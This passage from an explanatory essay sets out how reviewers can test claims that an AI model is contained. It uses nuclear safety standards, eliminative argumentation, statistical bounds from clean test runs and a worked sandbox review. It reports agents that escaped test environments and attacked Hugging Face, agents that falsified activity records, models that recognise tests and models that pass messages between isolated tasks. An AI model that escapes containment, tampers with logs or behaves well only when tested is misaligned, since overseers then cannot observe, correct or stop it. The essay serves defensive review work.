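The first four steps test whether the harm can arise. The fifth assumes that it can, so a reviewer should take it even if the first four reveal no problem.

### From a slogan to a claim

The claim "the model is contained" is hard to test because it doesn't specify what the model can't reach, from which machines, or for how long. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and worries that talk of auditing them is premature.

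Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, partly answers this complaint. It divides the argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe into eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and that the company has missed. Claim 6 is that, even if they do have one, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Claim 7 is that the company has considered enough ways for things to go wrong. A reviewer can challenge each of these separately, although "somewhat likely" is vague.

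A reviewer also needs to know which system the restated claim covers. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, point out that the system under review may be a model alone, an agent with its tools, or that agent and the monitors around it. For example, "This program can't give anyone a drug" may be true of a dosing adviser alone but false of the adviser and pump together.

For step 3, the reviewer needs evidence that the system can't alter. According to Lu and Bengio, the agents that attacked Hugging Face developed ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another, and about 7 percent of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio suggest sending a copy of an agent's actions and network activity through a one-way channel to a separate monitor, which never queries the agent or writes to storage that the agent can reach. Using another AI to read the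 records is a poor substitute. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who called the AI tools that investigators used on the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

### The nuclear standard for "it cannot happen"

Nuclear regulators have defined what a designer must show before excluding an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) standard for nuclear power plant design, SSR-2/1, requires designers to "practically eliminate" any sequence of events that could cause an early or large release of radioactive material. A release is early if it comes too soon for measures such as evacuation to be fully effective.

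A sequence counts as practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if the designer can conclude with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. The second case requires both a low probability and good reason to trust the estimate. A calculation that gives a probability of one in a billion but relies on an untested model meets only the first requirement.

Under SSG-88, the IAEA's guide to the concept, designers should identify the dangerous sequences and justify excluding each one. A calculated probability below some general cut-off isn't enough on its own. Even if the reactor core is unlikely to melt, for instance, designers still have to protect the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, against a melted core.

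A design can prevent a hazard in one place without preventing it elsewhere. Overheated fuel rods react with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode if it mixes with air. Operators of some reactors therefore fill the containment with nitrogen, so that hydrogen inside it has almost no oxygen to burn with. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had this protection in March 2011, but hydrogen leaked out of the containments into the surrounding buildings, which were full of ordinary air, and three of those buildings exploded. A reviewer who had restated the claim as "no hydrogen explosion inside the containment" would have had an obvious reason to ask what would happen if hydrogen leaked out.

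SSR-2/1 also requires emergency plans, as the fifth and last level of defence, even though designers must already have practically eliminated the worst releases. The IAEA therefore doesn't accept the claim that a release can't happen as a reason to have no plan for it. This expense is easier to justify for nuclear plants than for most systems, because a large release could make a region uninhabitable.

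### Eliminating doubts

For step 4, a reviewer can use eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed and described in a 2015 report. Under this method, confidence in a claim should grow as people identify and eliminate reasons to doubt it. Even a large amount of supporting evidence adds little confidence if it doesn't address the most serious doubt.

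One of their examples is the claim that a light will come on when somebody flips the switch. It might not, if the bulb is defective, the power is off or the switch isn't wired to the lamp. To check whether the bulb is defective, somebody shakes it and hears no rattle. But the listener may be hard of hearing, or the bulb may be a type that doesn't rattle when it fails, so the test raises two new doubts.

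Goodenough and colleagues record progress in the form 2|3, meaning that the reviewer has eliminated two of the three known doubts. They don't treat it as a fraction, because one doubt may matter far more than the other two, and a claim at 2|3 isn't 67 percent likely to be true. If somebody thinks of a fourth doubt, a claim at 3|3 drops to 3|4 and looks worse, although the reviewer now knows more. If a manager rewards high scores, reviewers will therefore list fewer doubts.

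The method can't eliminate a doubt that nobody has thought of, and designers tend to list the doubts they have already answered. A reviewer can ask other people, ideally including someone who has repaired a similar system, to add to the list before they see the designers' answers.

### What 300 clean tests show

Designers often answer a doubt with test results. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

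(1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives p = 0.00994, or about 1 percent. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 trials without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so such a result puts a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the failure rate. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

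A bound of 1 percent sounds reassuring until the system goes into heavy use:

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this allows in 100,000 similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to about 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Up to about 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | Fewer than 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but clean trials can't show that it is zero. A claim that something is impossible therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as an inspection that finds no network hardware in the machine.

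Even the 1 percent bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester ran 30 different tasks ten times each, and the system either always fails a given task or never does, the 300 runs count as only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to almost 10 percent. Chan told reporters in September that the evaluations AI companies publish before a release may not have represented how people then used the model.

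A model that recognises tests weakens the bound further. Suppose it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 270 of the 300 trials. Only the other 30 provide evidence about how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound is again almost 10 percent, which allows nearly 10,000 failures in 100,000 runs. If the model recognised all 300, the tests would provide no bound. The tester usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognised. Cotra raises the related problem that a company's training may simply have taught a model to do well on the benchmarks that measure its alignment.

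The formula also assumes that p stays the same. An agent that adapts to each failed attempt, or reads another agent's notes on what worked, becomes more likely to succeed as the runs go on. Hundreds more escapes may then follow the first, as happened in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Testing such a system is still a very good way to disprove a safety claim, because one escape is enough.

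### Tracing the accident that can't happen

Step 5 can feel like an insult to the designer, so it helps to treat it as routine. The reviewer chooses a time, preferably an inconvenient one, and asks who would notice the event, how soon, and what they could do. It is easy to forget to ask what the system does by default (Ariane 5's guidance units shut themselves down, and the Cruise car pulled over) and which safeguards people switched off because they believed the claim.

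Software can take many actions before people stop it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI reported that a central system can now stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every two seconds would take about 17 more actions in that time. If staff first spent 30 minutes checking whether the alarm was real, the agent would take 900 actions during the check. For the clearest signals, such as traffic from a sealed machine to the internet, it therefore makes sense for the monitor to stop the job automatically and for people to investigate afterwards, as OpenAI now does in training.

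### Risk that has moved, and Article 9(5)

A reviewer can look for transferred risk by asking who has more work or faces more danger because of the design. Often it is someone outside the project, such as people living near a bleach factory or a nurse who now has to check a program's advice.

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Article 9(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the residual risk of each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, to a level judged acceptable. A provider that removes one hazard and enlarges two others might meet the first requirement but not the second. The article also sets an order of measures much like ISO's. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and then give information and, where appropriate, training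 to the organisations that use the system.

The EU has postponed Article 9(5) from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. The article would not have required a review of the sealed environments that failed in 2026, because the Act exempts most research and testing that companies do before putting a system on the market.

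### What reopens the claim

Approving a claim with no end date means assuming that nothing will change. The reviewer should list the changes that would make any of the claim's assumptions false, and name someone to watch for them. Setting an end date is also useful, in case something changes that nobody anticipated.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released and some internal uses. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists two triggers for an update: a material change in a model's capabilities and a new integration that raises risk. There is also a formal review at least every 12 months. Both triggers are sensible, and the second would prompt an update when somebody connects a dosing adviser to a pump, provided that the customer reports the connection.

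A trigger works only if people can tell when they have reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed, unnoticed, the early warning threshold that should have prompted the company to take a new look.

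### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument

Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. This claim about likelihood is easier to defend than a claim that the harm can't happen, but a reviewer can test it in the same way. Jurkovic and colleagues did so in an outside review for METR in October.

The reviewers accepted the conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training did much less to persuade them. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk had one existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

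In effect, METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion for a different reason, and that reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. An argument from good alignment might carry over to the next model, but an argument from limited ability has to be made again for each new model. Anthropic itself warns, in its list of limitations, that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

METR (2026) had already raised some of these doubts in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehavior. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That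 use is real evidence, but mostly about harms that would appear within such a short period.

The October review was light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR's conclusions did not change during the company's checks. Reviewers who work from a document can find gaps in its reasoning, but they can't detect physical oversights, such as a cable left plugged in.

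For its work on AI research in November, METR had much deeper access to Anthropic's data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that the evidence wouldn't help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's.

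### OpenAI's continuous tests and safety cases

OpenAI has been rebuilding its test environments since the summer. In August it stopped some training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI stopped again in September after another model got out. Its October report, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes the replacement, an offline environment that OpenAI attacked with its own strongest models.

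These attackers found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes, and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened the defences before resuming its most advanced training. By November its strongest models were testing the containment continually.

Continual testing suits a sealed environment because the environment's configuration can change on any day. The open connection in Anthropic's hacking tests went unnoticed for about seven months, whereas a daily check from inside the environment would probably have found it within a day. Attacks by a strong model can also uncover flaws that no checklist includes, but only those the model is able to find and does report. The next model may be better at escaping than the one that tested the environment, so OpenAI can't rely on the older model's clean result when it starts to train the newer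 one.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and a model now needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. In September, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the first ones will probably fall well short of those for aircraft. They can still be useful if they set out assumptions that an outsider could check. OpenAI wrote the cases and runs the tests itself, and others have so far published little evidence on how well either works.

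### "This test environment has no internet access"

To see the whole procedure at work, suppose a company wants to test a new model's hacking skills. A contractor has built 40 practice machines, and the company plans 20,000 runs during March. It will switch off the classifiers that normally block hacking, on the grounds that "this test environment has no internet access". A reviewer spends four days on the claim and writes up these findings:

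1. **Restated claim.** During the March runs, no program on the 40 practice machines can exchange data with any computer outside the practice network, apart from the channel that carries the model's commands and their results. The original sentence didn't mention the company's own internal network, which the model could also damage.

2. **Assumptions.** The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic. No machine has a second connection. The server that supplies software packages can't fetch anything from outside. The command channel carries nothing else. Nobody changes the configuration during March.

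3. **System as built.** I tried to reach an outside address from every machine. Thirty-eight failed, as they should, but two succeeded. The contractor had added them later from an older template. All 40 could also look up the addresses of outside websites, and a program can hide data in such requests. The claim was false when the company made it. The contractor has fixed both faults, and all 40 machines passed when I repeated the checks.

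4. **Defeaters.** Colleagues and I listed nine doubts and eliminated seven. The eighth is that the package server can still download new software on request. This must stop before testing begins. The ninth is an unknown flaw in the software that separates the practice machines from the computers they run on. I can't eliminate it. The company also ran an older model 300 times with instructions to escape, and it never did. That result would allow up to 200 escapes in 20,000 runs, even if the new model were no better at escaping.

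5. **If it happens anyway.** Suppose the model gets out at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The classifiers are off, its instructions tell it that every target is simulated, and staff read the records on Mondays. It could attack real companies for more than two days. The company needs a monitor outside the practice network that ends a run when any traffic leaves, and someone on call who can stop all the runs. The instructions should forbid internet access instead of describing it as impossible.

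6. **Transferred risk.** With a fixed store of packages, some tasks may lack software they need and become impossible, which gives the model a reason to look for a way out. Engineers may also be tempted to bring in missing files on their own laptops. Somebody should solve every task inside the sealed environment first, and one named person should approve any new files.

7. **Reopening.** This approval ends on 31 March. It ends sooner if the company changes the model, the machine template or the firewall, adds a service, or gets an alert that it can't explain.

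The reviewer rejects the original sentence and approves the runs on condition that the company seals the package server and makes the changes in findings 5 and 6. The company can then say that it knows of no route from these 40 machines to the outside, and that a monitor will end any run in which one is found. This is less impressive than "no internet access", but staff who read it will know that they still have to watch for such routes.

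The two misconfigured machines were easy to find, but neither a better theory of AI nor another 300 runs on the other 38 machines would have revealed them. The unknown flaw in finding 4 may matter more in the long run, and finding 5 contains the only response to it.

### When a lighter review is enough

A full review takes skilled people away from other work, and acting on its recommendations costs money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes OpenAI's new controls as a substantial overhead on training. Reviewers can also do harm by demanding so much paperwork that designers stop reporting changes.

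A rough estimate can show whether a review is worth its cost. Suppose a four-day review costs $4,000, an environment like the one above has a 2 percent chance of having an open connection, and an open connection would cause $1 million of damage on average. The expected loss is $20,000. A review that catches nine in ten such faults would save $18,000 on average, well above its cost. If the program under test could do at most $10,000 of damage, the same review would save at most $180 on average, far less than it costs.

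A light review is reasonable when the worst outcome is mild and people can undo it, as with a program that sorts holiday photos and keeps the originals. It can also be enough when the source of the harm is plainly absent, as when a reviewer can see that there is no railcar on a siding. It is much harder to justify for a system that searches for gaps, or for a claim that people will use as a reason to switch off other safeguards. It is easier to justify for a familiar design, because a reviewer who has examined twenty similar plants knows where the faults tend to be.

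When time is short, the reviewer should keep steps 1, 3 and 5. Restating the claim may take half an hour. Trying to reach an outside address from each of 40 machines takes a short script and a few minutes. To learn what would happen at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the reviewer can talk to whoever is on call that weekend, and will sometimes find that nobody is on call.
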